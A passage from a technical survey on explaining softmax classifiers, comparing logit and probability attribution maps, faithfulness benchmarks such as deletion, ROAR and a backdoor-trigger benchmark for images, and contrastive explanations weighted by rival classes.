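E_k is the map for the logit of class k. If a region supports "cat" but supports "lynx" more strongly, it is positive in the logit map for "cat" but can be negative in the probability map for "cat".

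The direction of a feature's effect on the probability can also change from one image to the next. Suppose the classifier has a third feature, wheels, which affects only the truck logit, and a photograph contains a large truck that brings this logit to 6. With fur also present, the probability of cat is 0.018 without ear tufts and 0.035 with them. The tufts now raise the probability because cat gains more from truck than it loses to lynx. They add 1 to the cat logit in both photographs, so the logit explanation is the same even though their effects on the probability are opposite.

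### Interactions between features

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The toy logits have no interactions, since fur always adds 2 to the cat logit whatever the tufts are. The probability of cat is not additive, but that alone proves little, because a probability flattens out near 0 and 1 even when there are only two classes. A fairer scale is the log-odds, which removes this curvature:

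log(p_k / (1 - p_k)) = z_k - log Σ_(j≠k) exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the rivals only. For cat, the four combinations of features give:

| Features present | Cat logit | Log-odds of cat |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | -0.69 |
| Fur | 2 | -0.13 |
| Ear tufts | 1 | -2.05 |
| Both | 3 | -2.01 |

Fur raises the log-odds by 0.57 if there are no tufts and by only 0.04 if there are. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

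f_11 - f_10 - f_01 + f_00 = -2.01 + 0.13 + 2.05 - 0.69 = -0.52

The first index stands for fur and the second for tufts. The network never multiplies fur by tufts. They interact because fur helps cat only against truck. Without tufts, truck starts out as probable as lynx, so fur makes cat more probable by helping to rule out truck. When tufts are present, they have already almost ruled out truck in favour of lynx, so fur helps cat little because it doesn't distinguish cats from lynxes.

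With only two classes, the interaction is zero. If lynx is the only rival, the log-odds of cat are the margin z_cat - z_lynx, which is additive because z_cat and z_lynx both are. Here the margin equals -2 times the tufts, so its four values are 0, 0, -2 and -2. With a second rival, the log-odds include the logarithm of a sum, which is additive only in special cases, such as when only one of the two features affects the margin between the rivals.

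This classifier's logits contain no interactions, but how much fur counts toward "cat" still varies from image to image.

### Classes that can never win

Suppose the toy classifier gets a fourth class, bobcat, with a weight of 2 on fur and 2 on ear tufts. For the image with both features, bobcat's logit is 4, higher than cat's. Input times gradient attributes 2 to each feature, and the map looks like solid evidence for a bobcat. Yet the classifier can never prefer bobcat to all the other classes, because bobcat's weights are exactly halfway between those of cat and lynx. Its logit is therefore always halfway between theirs, so either cat's or lynx's is always at least as high.

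The general proof for a linear final layer without biases takes two lines. Let h be the vector of features, and suppose that the weight vector of class c is a weighted average of its rivals' vectors, w_c = Σ_j a_j w_j, where the a_j are non-negative and sum to one. Then:

z_c = w_c · h = Σ_j a_j (w_j · h) = Σ_j a_j z_j ≤ the largest z_j

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some rival always scores at least as high as class c. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved a version of this in *Stolen Probability* (2020) for language models, which are classifiers whose classes are the possible next words or word fragments. The weight vector of such a class lies inside the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The class's probability also has an upper limit, which is one third for bobcat because exp(z_bobcat) is never more than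 the average of exp(z_cat) and exp(z_lynx).

Demeter and colleagues argue correctly that a bias changes the ceiling only by a constant factor, but that change can be enough to let the class win. With a bias of 1, bobcat would win on an image with fur of 1 and tufts of 0.5, where the logits are 4 for bobcat, 3.5 for lynx, 2.5 for cat and 0 for truck. Restricting the features can have the opposite effect. If ear tufts cannot be negative, the toy cat class can no longer win, since its weights are never higher than lynx's. It can at most tie with lynx, when there are no tufts.

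The effect is easy to find in small language models. Demeter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia text and looked for words whose vectors lay inside the hull. With 50 features, the 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities averaged a peak of 0.004% on the training text, compared with 44% for the top 500 unflagged words. With 200 features, the averages were 0.113% and 99%. Thousands of words were flagged, but that count is less informative because the detection method was approximate and they set it to flag at least 1,000 words in every model.

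Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced this with an exact test that includes biases. For each class, they use a linear program to search for a feature vector that scores the class above every other class. If none exists, the model can never predict that class. To save time, they first run a quick search that finds such a vector for most of the classes, which here are words, and then apply the exact test to the rest.

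Grivas and colleagues found no such words in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, and all 13 came from one collection of 32 models. Most of the affected vocabulary entries were single characters or fragments left by encoding errors. Only two were recognisable word stems, both rare. These models could never output the affected entries by choosing the most probable next word, but the researchers did not test beam search, which compares several candidate sentences and is more common in translation. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* reports the same kind of check on two more transformer language models, with no affected words in either.

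Unwinnable classes are rare because modern networks have many features. In simulations with random weights and 10,000 classes, Grivas and colleagues expected none beyond about 30 features. Image classifiers often have more features than classes. The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied, for example, had 4,096 features and 1,000 classes. When features outnumber classes, weight vectors in general position can produce any ranking of the classes, although the earlier layers may never compute the features that some rankings require.

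With fewer features, some rankings become impossible even if every class can score highest. Four classes and two features allow only 12 of the 24 possible orders. This may matter little for language models, because *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random final layer can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top candidates.

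Training can be a bigger obstacle than geometry. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, with suitable weights, two features are enough to make any class the top prediction. They then trained a transformer with 576 features on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. The model learned the pattern with small vocabularies but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate they tried, even though suitable weights exist.

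Each sigmoid output is thresholded separately, so a label halfway between two others can still be positive. But some combinations of labels can be impossible, as *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) describes. In the example without biases, no image could be labeled both "cat" and "lynx" without also being labeled "bobcat", because the bobcat logit is the average of the other two and is positive whenever both of them are.

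### Repairing the curves of an additive model

The pneumonia model is a generalized additive model, with one curve per feature. With many classes, such a model has one curve for each feature and class, and a softmax turns the class totals into probabilities. Reading the curves requires no attribution method, so they show what goes wrong when readers look at one class at a time.

Zhang and colleagues drew six such models with three classes and a single feature. All three curves rise in one model and fall in another, while the other four include a mixture of rising and falling curves, a large drop in the middle, and curves that oscillate. All six models make identical predictions because they differ only by a function added to all three curves. In each, the probability of class A rises steadily with the feature while the probabilities of B and C fall. A domain expert who saw only the mixed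 version, where the curves for A and B both rise, would wrongly conclude that B becomes more likely as the feature increases.

Zhang and colleagues wanted curves that people could read one at a time, as they do with binary models, and set two conditions, which they call axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** wherever a class's curve rises or falls, the log-probability of that class must move in the same direction, on average over the data points with that feature value.
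- **Smoothness:** of all the versions of the model that make the same predictions, the chosen one must have the least total variation in its curves, measured by squared slopes and jumps. This removes jumps that appear in all the curves at once and have no effect on predictions.

A two-class model can satisfy both conditions by assigning half of its single curve to "dies" and minus half to "survives". To show that a solution exists for any number of classes, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that changes in logits rank the classes in the same order as changes in their probabilities. In the toy classifier, adding ear tufts to fur changes the logits of lynx, cat and truck by 3, 1 and 0, and multiplies their probabilities by 1.87, 0.25 and 0.09. The logit changes don't show which classes gain probability and which lose it, but subtracting a suitable amount from all of them makes the values positive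 for classes that gain and negative for classes that lose.

The post-processing method API (Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability) adjusts the classes' curves separately for each feature and each feature value. It subtracts the average slope of all the classes' curves from each one. If this leaves a curve sloping the wrong way, the method changes the common shift just enough to make that curve flat. The predictions do not change, because every adjustment is the same for all the classes.

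For a linear model such as the toy classifier, the slopes are the weights. The average weight is 4/3 for fur and 4/3 for tufts, and subtracting it gives:

| Class | Fur | Ear tufts |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.67 | -0.33 |
| Lynx | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Truck | -1.33 | -1.33 |

All the signs match the direction the probabilities move, so no further adjustment is needed. The version with 2 subtracted from every tuft weight gives the same table. Cat's tuft weight, which was 1 in one version and -1 in the other, now has a single value with the right sign.

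Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on records of all live births in the United States in 2011, with twelve classes: alive, ten specific causes of death, and other causes. The usual way to plot such a model sets the curves for one base class, here "alive", to zero. In that plot, the curves for all eleven causes of death fall as birthweight rises from 0 to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the causes looked so alike.

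After post-processing, the curves for the different causes of death diverged. The risk of death from complications of premature birth was still highest for the lightest babies, but the risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms, and the risk from accidents was lower for the smallest babies. The original accident curve had correctly shown the odds of accidental death relative to survival. For the smallest babies, those odds rise even as the probability of accidental death falls, because survival becomes so much less likely. Medical experts confirmed that the new patterns agreed with existing knowledge. This supports the readability of the curves, although Zhang and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of what readers concluded from the two versions.

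The standard form removes the arbitrary shift and gets the average direction right, but it still has one curve per class, so it cannot show effects that depend on the other features. In the photograph with the large truck, ear tufts raise the probability of cat even though the repaired weight is -0.33. If such photographs are rare, the average direction remains negative and the curve does not show the exception. The interaction of -0.52 between fur and tufts also remains, because the repair does not change the log-odds. A class that was unwinnable before the repair still is, and its own curves still show nothing unusual.

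Additive models also have ambiguities that do not come from softmax. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that a constant can move from one feature's curve to another's without changing the total. Centring each curve fixes this, but the ambiguity caused by correlated features is harder to resolve. If two features are always equal, the model can assign the whole effect to either one and predict equally well. In a simulated example with seven related features, two different sets of three gave nearly the same prediction error, 0.528 and 0.539, with different curves. Shifts across classes cannot resolve this ambiguity, because it concerns which features the effect is assigned to.

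In a deep network, the common shift can depend on all the pixels at once, and there are no separate curves to adjust. Subtracting the average logit from each logit still removes the shift and gives every class a uniquely defined score. This score compares the class with all the other classes equally, however probable each one is for the image.

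## How can one test whether a single-class explanation is faithful?

People use attribution methods because they do not know how a network reaches its outputs, so they rarely have a correct attribution map to compare against. Some tests instead check localisation, or whether the map highlights the object the class is named after. Others check faithfulness, for example by removing the features with the highest attributions and measuring whether the output changes as the map predicts.

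Localisation and faithfulness can conflict. The bird classifier that Setpal and Liu describe used the background as well as the bird, so a faithful map for "waterbird" would highlight some of the water. A map that covered only the bird would localise perfectly but would not show that the classifier relied on the background.

### Which output should the map predict?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that tests of faithfulness observe a classifier only through a single score, such as the probability or logit of one class, and keep that class fixed while the input changes. The choice of score can decide the result. For the toy image with fur and ear tufts, removing features has these effects:

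| Features removed | Cat logit | Cat probability | Highest-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.119 | Lynx |
| Ear tufts | 2 | 0.468 | Cat and lynx tie |
| Fur | 1 | 0.114 | Lynx |
| Both | 0 | 0.333 | All three tie |

Input times gradient for the cat logit assigns 2 to fur and 1 to ear tufts, which predicts the logit column exactly. It fails to predict the probability column, because removing the tufts lowers the cat logit by 1 but makes "cat" about four times as probable. A test that tracks only the predicted class would show that lynx is no longer the single most probable class when the tufts are removed, but would show no change when the fur is removed.

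Infidelity, a test that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, changes the input at random and averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the score. The cat map has an infidelity of zero if the score is the logit. It also passes a completeness check, since 2 and 1 add up to 3, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to satisfy completeness pass this check trivially. A single-class map can therefore score perfectly on both tests and still mislead someone who wants to know whether ear tufts favour "cat".

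Most benchmarks test explanations of the predicted class, where the logit and the probability conflict less. Removing the tufts lowers the lynx logit from 5 to 2 and the lynx probability from 0.876 to 0.468. Removing the fur lowers the logit to 3 but the probability only to 0.844. Both removals lower both outputs, but fur looks two-thirds as important as tufts on the logit and less than a tenth as important on the probability. Good results for predicted classes are therefore weak evidence that a method can explain why the network rejected some other class.

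Tests of faithfulness can disagree even when the score is fixed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common criteria, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score drops without the selected features, and sufficiency measures how far it drops when only those features remain. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice of test.

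### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game tests localisation without hand-drawn outlines of objects. The tester tiles images of different classes into one large picture, computes the map for one of the classes, and measures how much of it falls on the right tile:

L_i = positive attribution inside tile i / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid scores 0.25. The game detects maps that hardly depend on the class, because a map that outlines everything in the picture cannot score well for all four classes.

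But a faithful map can also score badly. Suppose a toy grid has two tiles, a cat with fur and no ear tufts and a lynx with both, and the network adds up the tiles' contributions. Fur adds 2 to the cat logit and ear tufts add 1, so the cat tile contributes 2 and the lynx tile 3. An exact map of the cat logit scores 2/5 = 0.4, worse than the 0.5 for an evenly spread map. Subtracting 2 from every class's weight on ear tufts changes no prediction, yet it raises the score to 0.5, because the tufts' contribution becomes negative and the game counts only positive contributions.

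Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used only images that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so that each tile would contain little evidence for the other classes. The toy cat would not pass this filter. However, confidence depends on the differences between logits, so a tile can strongly favour its own class while still raising the logits of others. In one of their grids, which contained two dogs of different breeds, covering the second dog changed the logit for the first dog's breed. A map of that logit should therefore include both dogs, but the game penalises this.

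Rao and colleagues therefore built grids in which they controlled what could affect each logit. In DiFull, each tile passes through the network separately and has its own final classifier. The other tiles cannot influence the logit for that tile's class, so any attribution to them must be wrong. DiPart, a less strict version, processes the whole grid at once and separates only the final pooling, so tiles can still have some influence across their borders. In both designs, the top-left and bottom-right tiles show the same class, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

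Grad-CAM localised well in the ordinary game but failed this test. In DiFull it highlighted both images of the repeated class, because it averages each feature map's gradient over all locations and so cannot distinguish the connected tile from the disconnected one. Plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero by construction. DiFull can prove that a map is wrong, but as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show which pixels matter inside the correct tile. Its guarantee also applies only to the logit. If the separate logits went through a shared softmax, the lynx tile would lower the probability of cat, and a map of that probability should include it.

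Rao and colleagues also compared methods at the same depth. Grad-CAM usually explains only the end of the network, whereas gradient methods at the pixels explain all of it. They ran every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer, with 2,000 maps per method for each grid design. In the ordinary game, gradient-based maps at the pixels were almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. At the final layer, input times gradient and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer at which it is usually applied.

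An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same trends across seven networks. It added layer-wise relevance propagation, which got the best scores at every depth, but only with well-chosen rules. The best configuration passed down only positive contributions through nearly all the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues had found that positive-only rules can make the maps for different classes almost identical. Both results can hold if the upper layers, which used a different rule, select the right tile and the lower layers then highlight whatever is in it. The game's score also includes only positive attributions, which favours such rules.

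On VGG networks, smoothing pixel-level integrated gradients with a very wide filter also raised their score above that of Grad-CAM at the final layer. The filter removes noise that hides a real pattern, but it adds no information about the network, so the higher score shows better localisation and not a more detailed account of the computation.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the standard removal tests for images in *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the probability of the class. A fast drop, which gives a small area under the curve, counts as good. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a fast rise counts as good. The empty image is usually black, grey or heavily blurred, according to *Poly-CAM* (2022).

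*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) points out that both tests use only the ranking of the pixels. For the original toy image, the maps of the cat logit and the cat probability both rank fur first, so deletion gives them the same score, even though tufts count for "cat" in one map and against it in the other.

When the rankings differ, the tracked output can decide which map scores better. Suppose the animal has a thinner coat, with fur at 0.4 instead of 1. The logit map now gives fur 0.8 and tufts 1, so the test removes the tufts first. The probability map still gives tufts a negative value, so the test removes the fur first.

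| Order of removal | Cat logit at each step | Cat probability at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Tufts, then fur | 1.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.117, 0.408, 0.333 |
| Fur, then tufts | 1.8, 1, 0 | 0.117, 0.114, 0.333 |

Lower scores are better, and each map does best when the test tracks the output it was computed from, whether logit or probability. A benchmark that ranks logit maps by their effect on probabilities therefore mixes the quality of the method with the choice of target.

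Probabilities also respond weakly when the network is confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example with two redundant cues, where removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. It proposes explaining the log-odds of the predicted class, which, unlike the logit, still depend on the other classes.

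Some tests instead measure whether the network's decision changes. In addition to deletion and insertion, *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports the network's accuracy after the most or the least important regions are removed from a whole set of images. Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes the correct class in score or falls behind it. It therefore reflects competition between classes, but misses changes too small to affect which class scores highest.

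The choice between deletion and insertion also affects which maps score well. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, because an image built up from nothing needs supporting detail. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original photograph. *Poly-CAM* warns that both procedures produce images unlike anything in the training data, and recommends visual inspection of the maps as the final standard. That advice is hard to accept because guided backpropagation produces maps that look convincing but are uninformative.

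Blanking out a region can also favor one class over another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested this on sensor recordings and other time series. Their score is the average gap between two probability curves, one from removing the least important points first and the other from removing the most important first. On one two-class dataset, the gap was large for many examples of one class and close to zero for the other, whatever replacement values they used. They suggest that the network associates certain replacement values with a class, so inserting them can strengthen the prediction that the test is meant to weaken.

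An average score can hide differences between classes. To account for this, Baer and colleagues subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores from the overall average. For one network on another two-class dataset, this reduced an occlusion method's score from 0.205 to -0.001, which means that practically all of its apparent success came from one class. With many classes, the same problem could make a method look good or bad depending on which classes the test images come from.

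In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer and colleagues compared removal tests with a measure of how well attribution maps overlap the known location of a pattern. They inserted the pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position in artificial noise, and made it stronger or longer in one class than in the other. Maps overlapped better with the true location for the stronger or longer class in seven of eight datasets, while the removal test favoured the other class in six of eight. Within each dataset and class, the two measures were only weakly correlated, from -0.18 to 0.29. This does not necessarily mean that either measure is broken, because a network may use only the edges of a pattern, as Baer and colleagues note, and a faithful map would then cover little of it.

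### Retraining after removal

If removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on, one solution is to train a new network on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. A bigger drop in accuracy is supposed to mean a better attribution method. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

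Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of this result to rival classes. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with negative attributions remain. These often lie on the object, because they support another class more than the correct one. The retrained network can learn from them, and its high accuracy makes the attribution map look unfaithful.

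They call one kind of feature behind this a weak positive contributor. Like ear tufts for "cat", it raises the logit of its class but lowers the probability:

1 < exp(a_c) < average over rivals j of exp(a_j)

Here a_j is the feature's contribution to the logit of class j, and the average weights each rival by its probability. Before the tufts are added, lynx has 88% of the rivals' probability and truck has 12%, so the average of exp(3) for lynx and exp(0) for truck is about 17.8, compared with exp(1) = 2.7 for cat. Adding the tufts therefore multiplies the odds of cat by 2.7/17.8 = 0.15, so a negative attribution on part of a cat can be correct.

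Cai and colleagues propose keeping the most important pixels instead of removing them. If the map is good, a network trained on those pixels alone should do well. To save computation, they also fine-tune the original network instead of training a new one, in the cheapest version adjusting only its final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this takes about one hundredth of the time. They pair it with a second test that removes pixels by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, and use the area between the two accuracy curves as the overall score. Higher is better:

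| Method | ResNet50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | -5.02 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input times gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The ImageNet results show that an explanation method that scores well on one network may not score well on another. Integrated gradients did well on the convolutional ResNet50 but hardly better than random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the path from the baseline may lie where the gradient is nearly flat, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel along it.

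The diagnosis of ROAR is convincing because the algebra does not depend on any particular attribution method. The case for the replacement is weaker. Part of the evidence for it is that it ranks integrated gradients above simpler methods, as theory predicts, but if the test is judged by its agreement with the theory, it cannot also be used to check the theory. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the accuracy of a new network shows whether the remaining pixels identify the class, not whether the old network used them. Fine-tuning only the final layer keeps the old features but replaces the weights that determine how the classes compete. A map could then pass because its pixels are useful for recognising lynxes in general, without explaining why the original weights put "lynx" ahead of "cat".

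Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, raise a problem that retraining cannot remove. The pattern of removed inputs can itself carry information about the class. For example, cutting a lynx out of an image leaves a lynx-shaped hole. They studied small logical tasks for which they could find every set of inputs that determines the answer. If the rule is "A or B" and both are true, either input is enough, so one map might highlight A alone and another both. Removing A first would leave the answer unchanged, so a removal test would penalise the first map even though A was a valid reason.

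They also included inputs that had no effect on the answer. Many methods gave these inputs scores above zero, or scores that varied strongly from case to case, and every method they analysed missed necessary information in some scenarios. These failures are harder to excuse because the tasks are far simpler than classifying photographs. A score of zero is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is irrelevant, and the arbitrary shift in softmax logits makes it even less reliable.

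### Planted triggers

Another way to know the correct explanation is to build it into the network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, did this with a backdoor attack, which alters the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, controls the network's prediction. They added a trigger to 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as a chosen target class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network assigned every triggered image to the target class, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%.

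The test computes a map for the target class on a triggered image and replaces the pixels the map ranks as most important with those from the clean original. If the map is good, this removes the trigger without creating an unnatural image. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on the network's behaviour by how often it still chose the target class and how far its outputs returned to their clean values. They also measured localisation, meaning how much of the trigger the map had found.

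They used this benchmark to compare maps of the logit with maps of the probability for nine methods on three datasets. Class activation methods, including Grad-CAM, tended to do better with probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path, such as integrated gradients, did better with logits. For methods that use the gradient at the image itself, logits located the trigger better, but the better choice varied when the test was whether the network still chose the target class.

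Lerma and Lucas expected the reverse for both Grad-CAM and path methods. They used logits with Grad-CAM because of vanishing gradients, but shrinking a whole map does not change the ranking of its pixels, and the benchmark uses only that ranking. The measurements by Yang and colleagues are better evidence than a few example maps, but they do not establish a general rule. For the plain gradient methods, Yang and colleagues took absolute values, which discards whether a pixel counts for or against the class. They recommend logits for path methods in the main text, but state in the appendix that the path methods explained probabilities.

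The difference between logit and probability maps became smaller as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading the probability over more classes. That is probably not the full explanation, since the trigger made the networks choose the target class almost every time on all three datasets. The gradient of the probability also subtracts an average over the other classes, and when there are many, their individual effects may partly cancel. The datasets also differed in image size, and the ImageNet network was deeper than the other two, so the number of classes may not be the cause. The finding does not make logit maps safe for large classifiers, because a network with a thousand classes behaves much like one with two when lynx and cat are the only plausible answers.

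A trigger is also an easy case because it raises the target class's logit, probability and rank together. A single-class map can therefore highlight it without any information about competing classes. By design, the benchmark contains no harder features, such as ear tufts on a cat.

Yang and colleagues checked whether replacing the pixels a map selected both reduced the output for the target class and restored the output for the image's true class, because the replacement could do the first without bringing back the original prediction. All nine methods were better at reducing the target class's output than at restoring the true class's. This is a plausible weakness of maps computed for the target class alone, since the pixels that most raise the target's logit may not be the ones that most lower the true class's logit.

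## What changes when an explanation compares a class with its rivals?

People who ask why a classifier chose "lynx" usually have an alternative in mind, such as "cat". *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) cites philosophers and social scientists who argue that people asking for an explanation implicitly want to know why one thing happened and not another. A contrastive explanation answers that question. The outcome ("lynx") is often called the fact and the alternative ("cat") the foil.

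Most contrastive methods for classifiers take the ordinary single-class explanation for one class and subtract the explanations for its rivals. They differ mainly in which rivals they subtract and how they weight each one.

### Four ways to weight the rivals

Let A_k(i) be the attribution of feature i for the logit of class k. A contrastive map for class c is then:

C_c(i) = A_c(i) - Σ_(s≠c) a_s A_s(i)

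The weights a_s are non-negative and sum to one, so anything added to every class's map cancels out. This removes the ambiguity that shift invariance causes in single-class maps. There are four common choices of weights:

- One chosen rival gets all the weight, for example because the user asked about it.
- The strongest rival, which is the one with the highest logit for this input, gets all the weight.
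- Every rival gets the same weight, 1/(K - 1).
- Each rival gets its softmax share, exp(z_s) / Σ_(k≠c) exp(z_k), which is the probability it would have if class c did not exist.

For the toy image with fur and ear tufts, the logits are 3 for cat, 5 for lynx and 0 for truck. Input times gradient gives these explanations of "cat":

| Comparison | Weight on lynx | Weight on truck | Fur | Ear tufts |
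|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cat logit alone) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen rival, truck | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strongest rival, lynx | 1 | 0 | 0 | -2 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Softmax shares | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.01 | -1.98 |

The plain average weights truck and lynx equally, although truck has a probability of less than 1%. Fur therefore gets a value of 1, mostly because trucks have no fur. Weighting the rivals by their softmax shares gives nearly the same result as comparing with lynx alone, because lynx is almost the only serious rival.

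Values from the strongest-rival comparison can change abruptly. Suppose the photograph also contains a truck, and the truck logit is 4.9. Lynx is still the strongest rival, so the ear tufts get -2. If the truck logit rises to 5.1, truck replaces lynx and the value for the tufts jumps to 1, although the probabilities barely change. When rivals are weighted by their softmax shares, the value only changes from -0.57 to -0.43.

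Wang and Wang found weaknesses in both simpler schemes when they tested them on a classifier of 200 bird species. The plain-average maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps, because the logits of an ordinary network already average roughly zero across classes. The strongest-rival maps for the two most probable species were exact negatives of each other, because each species was the other's strongest rival. These maps also left out the third most probable species. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the top species, a groove-billed ani, and the third, a shiny cowbird, but only the softmax-weighted map showed that it supported the cowbird more.

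### The link to probability and log-odds

Softmax shares also have a mathematical justification. The gradient of a class's probability, given earlier, is:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x_i - Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x_i)

The sum includes class c itself. Moving that term out of the sum leaves (1 - p_c) ∂z_c/∂x_i, and dividing everything in the bracket by 1 - p_c gives:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c (1 - p_c) × (∂z_c/∂x_i - Σ_(s≠c) [p_s / (1 - p_c)] ∂z_s/∂x_i)

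The fraction p_s / (1 - p_c) is the softmax share of rival s, so the gradient with softmax shares is proportional to the gradient of the probability, which equals it times p_c (1 - p_c). For "cat", this factor is 0.104, and multiplying -1.98 by it gives the -0.207 found earlier for ear tufts.

The gradient of the log-odds is exactly the expression in the second bracket, with no extra factor:

∂/∂x_i [z_c - log Σ_(s≠c) exp(z_s)] = ∂z_c/∂x_i - Σ_(s≠c) a_s ∂z_s/∂x_i

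The gradient of the log-odds, unlike that of the probability, does not vanish when the network is confident. For example, if the ear tufts have a value of 5, the derivative of the lynx log-odds is still 2.00.

Users therefore do not need to compute a separate map for each rival. Wang and Wang show that for input times gradient, Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, and several similar methods, it is enough to start from the probability instead of the logit. They include integrated gradients because it matches input times gradient for ReLU networks without biases when the baseline is zero. But this equivalence applies to logits, not probabilities. In the toy classifier, which has no biases, the two methods gave clearly different values for the cat probability.

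The log-odds of a class depend on the total probability of its rivals, but not on how that probability is divided among them. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 40%. Its log-odds are about -0.41 whether "lynx" has the other 60% or "lynx" and "truck" have 30% each. The classifier chooses "lynx" in the first case and "cat" in the second. An explanation of the log-odds describes how the features affect the odds of "cat" against all the other classes combined, which does not always explain why the classifier did or did not choose "cat".

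### Log-odds in data attribution

The log-odds are also useful for data attribution, which explains a prediction in terms of training examples instead of input features. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) describe the usual approach in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. Each training example gets a weight for a given test image, and the sum of the weights of the examples in a training set should predict the loss on that image. They estimate the weights with TRAK, which approximates the network's output by a linear function of its parameters and then calculates each example's influence on that simpler model.

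For classifiers, TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct class as the output to approximate. Let L be these log-odds. The probability of the correct class is then 1 / (1 + exp(-L)), so the cross-entropy loss is:

-log p_c = log(1 + exp(-L))

The right-hand side is the loss of a binary logistic classifier whose single logit is L. If the toy image's true label is cat, L is -2.01 and both sides equal 2.13. The identity is exact for any number of classes, so a method designed for binary logistic regression can handle a thousand-class network without leaving out the rival classes. L still depends on every class's logit, so this is different from training a separate cat model.

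The conversion of the loss is exact, but the linear model only approximates the network, and predicting the effect of training data remains difficult. Khaddaj and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual losses across networks trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet it was at most about 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. They attribute the low correlation to the limits of current estimation methods and to randomness in training.

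### Testing the comparison on birds

Wang and Wang tested whether weighted maps identify what separates two similar classes. They used VGG-16 networks fine-tuned on five datasets of similar-looking things, including the birds. They kept only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 10%, so that there was a real competition to explain. For each of the top two classes, they then blurred everything except the regions that its map marked as positive, and measured the class's relative probability:

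exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2))

This is the formula for the top class, where z_1 and z_2 are the logits of the top two classes. If the map is good, the relative probability of the class it explains should rise. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the negative regions, which should make that probability fall.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment on the birds with their own code. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that neither could benefit from blurring less. For the second most probable species, Grad-CAM with Gaussian blur gave these relative probabilities:

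| Regions kept | Map | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | None | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive | Single-class | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Positive | Weighted | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative | Single-class | 0.418 | 0.402 |
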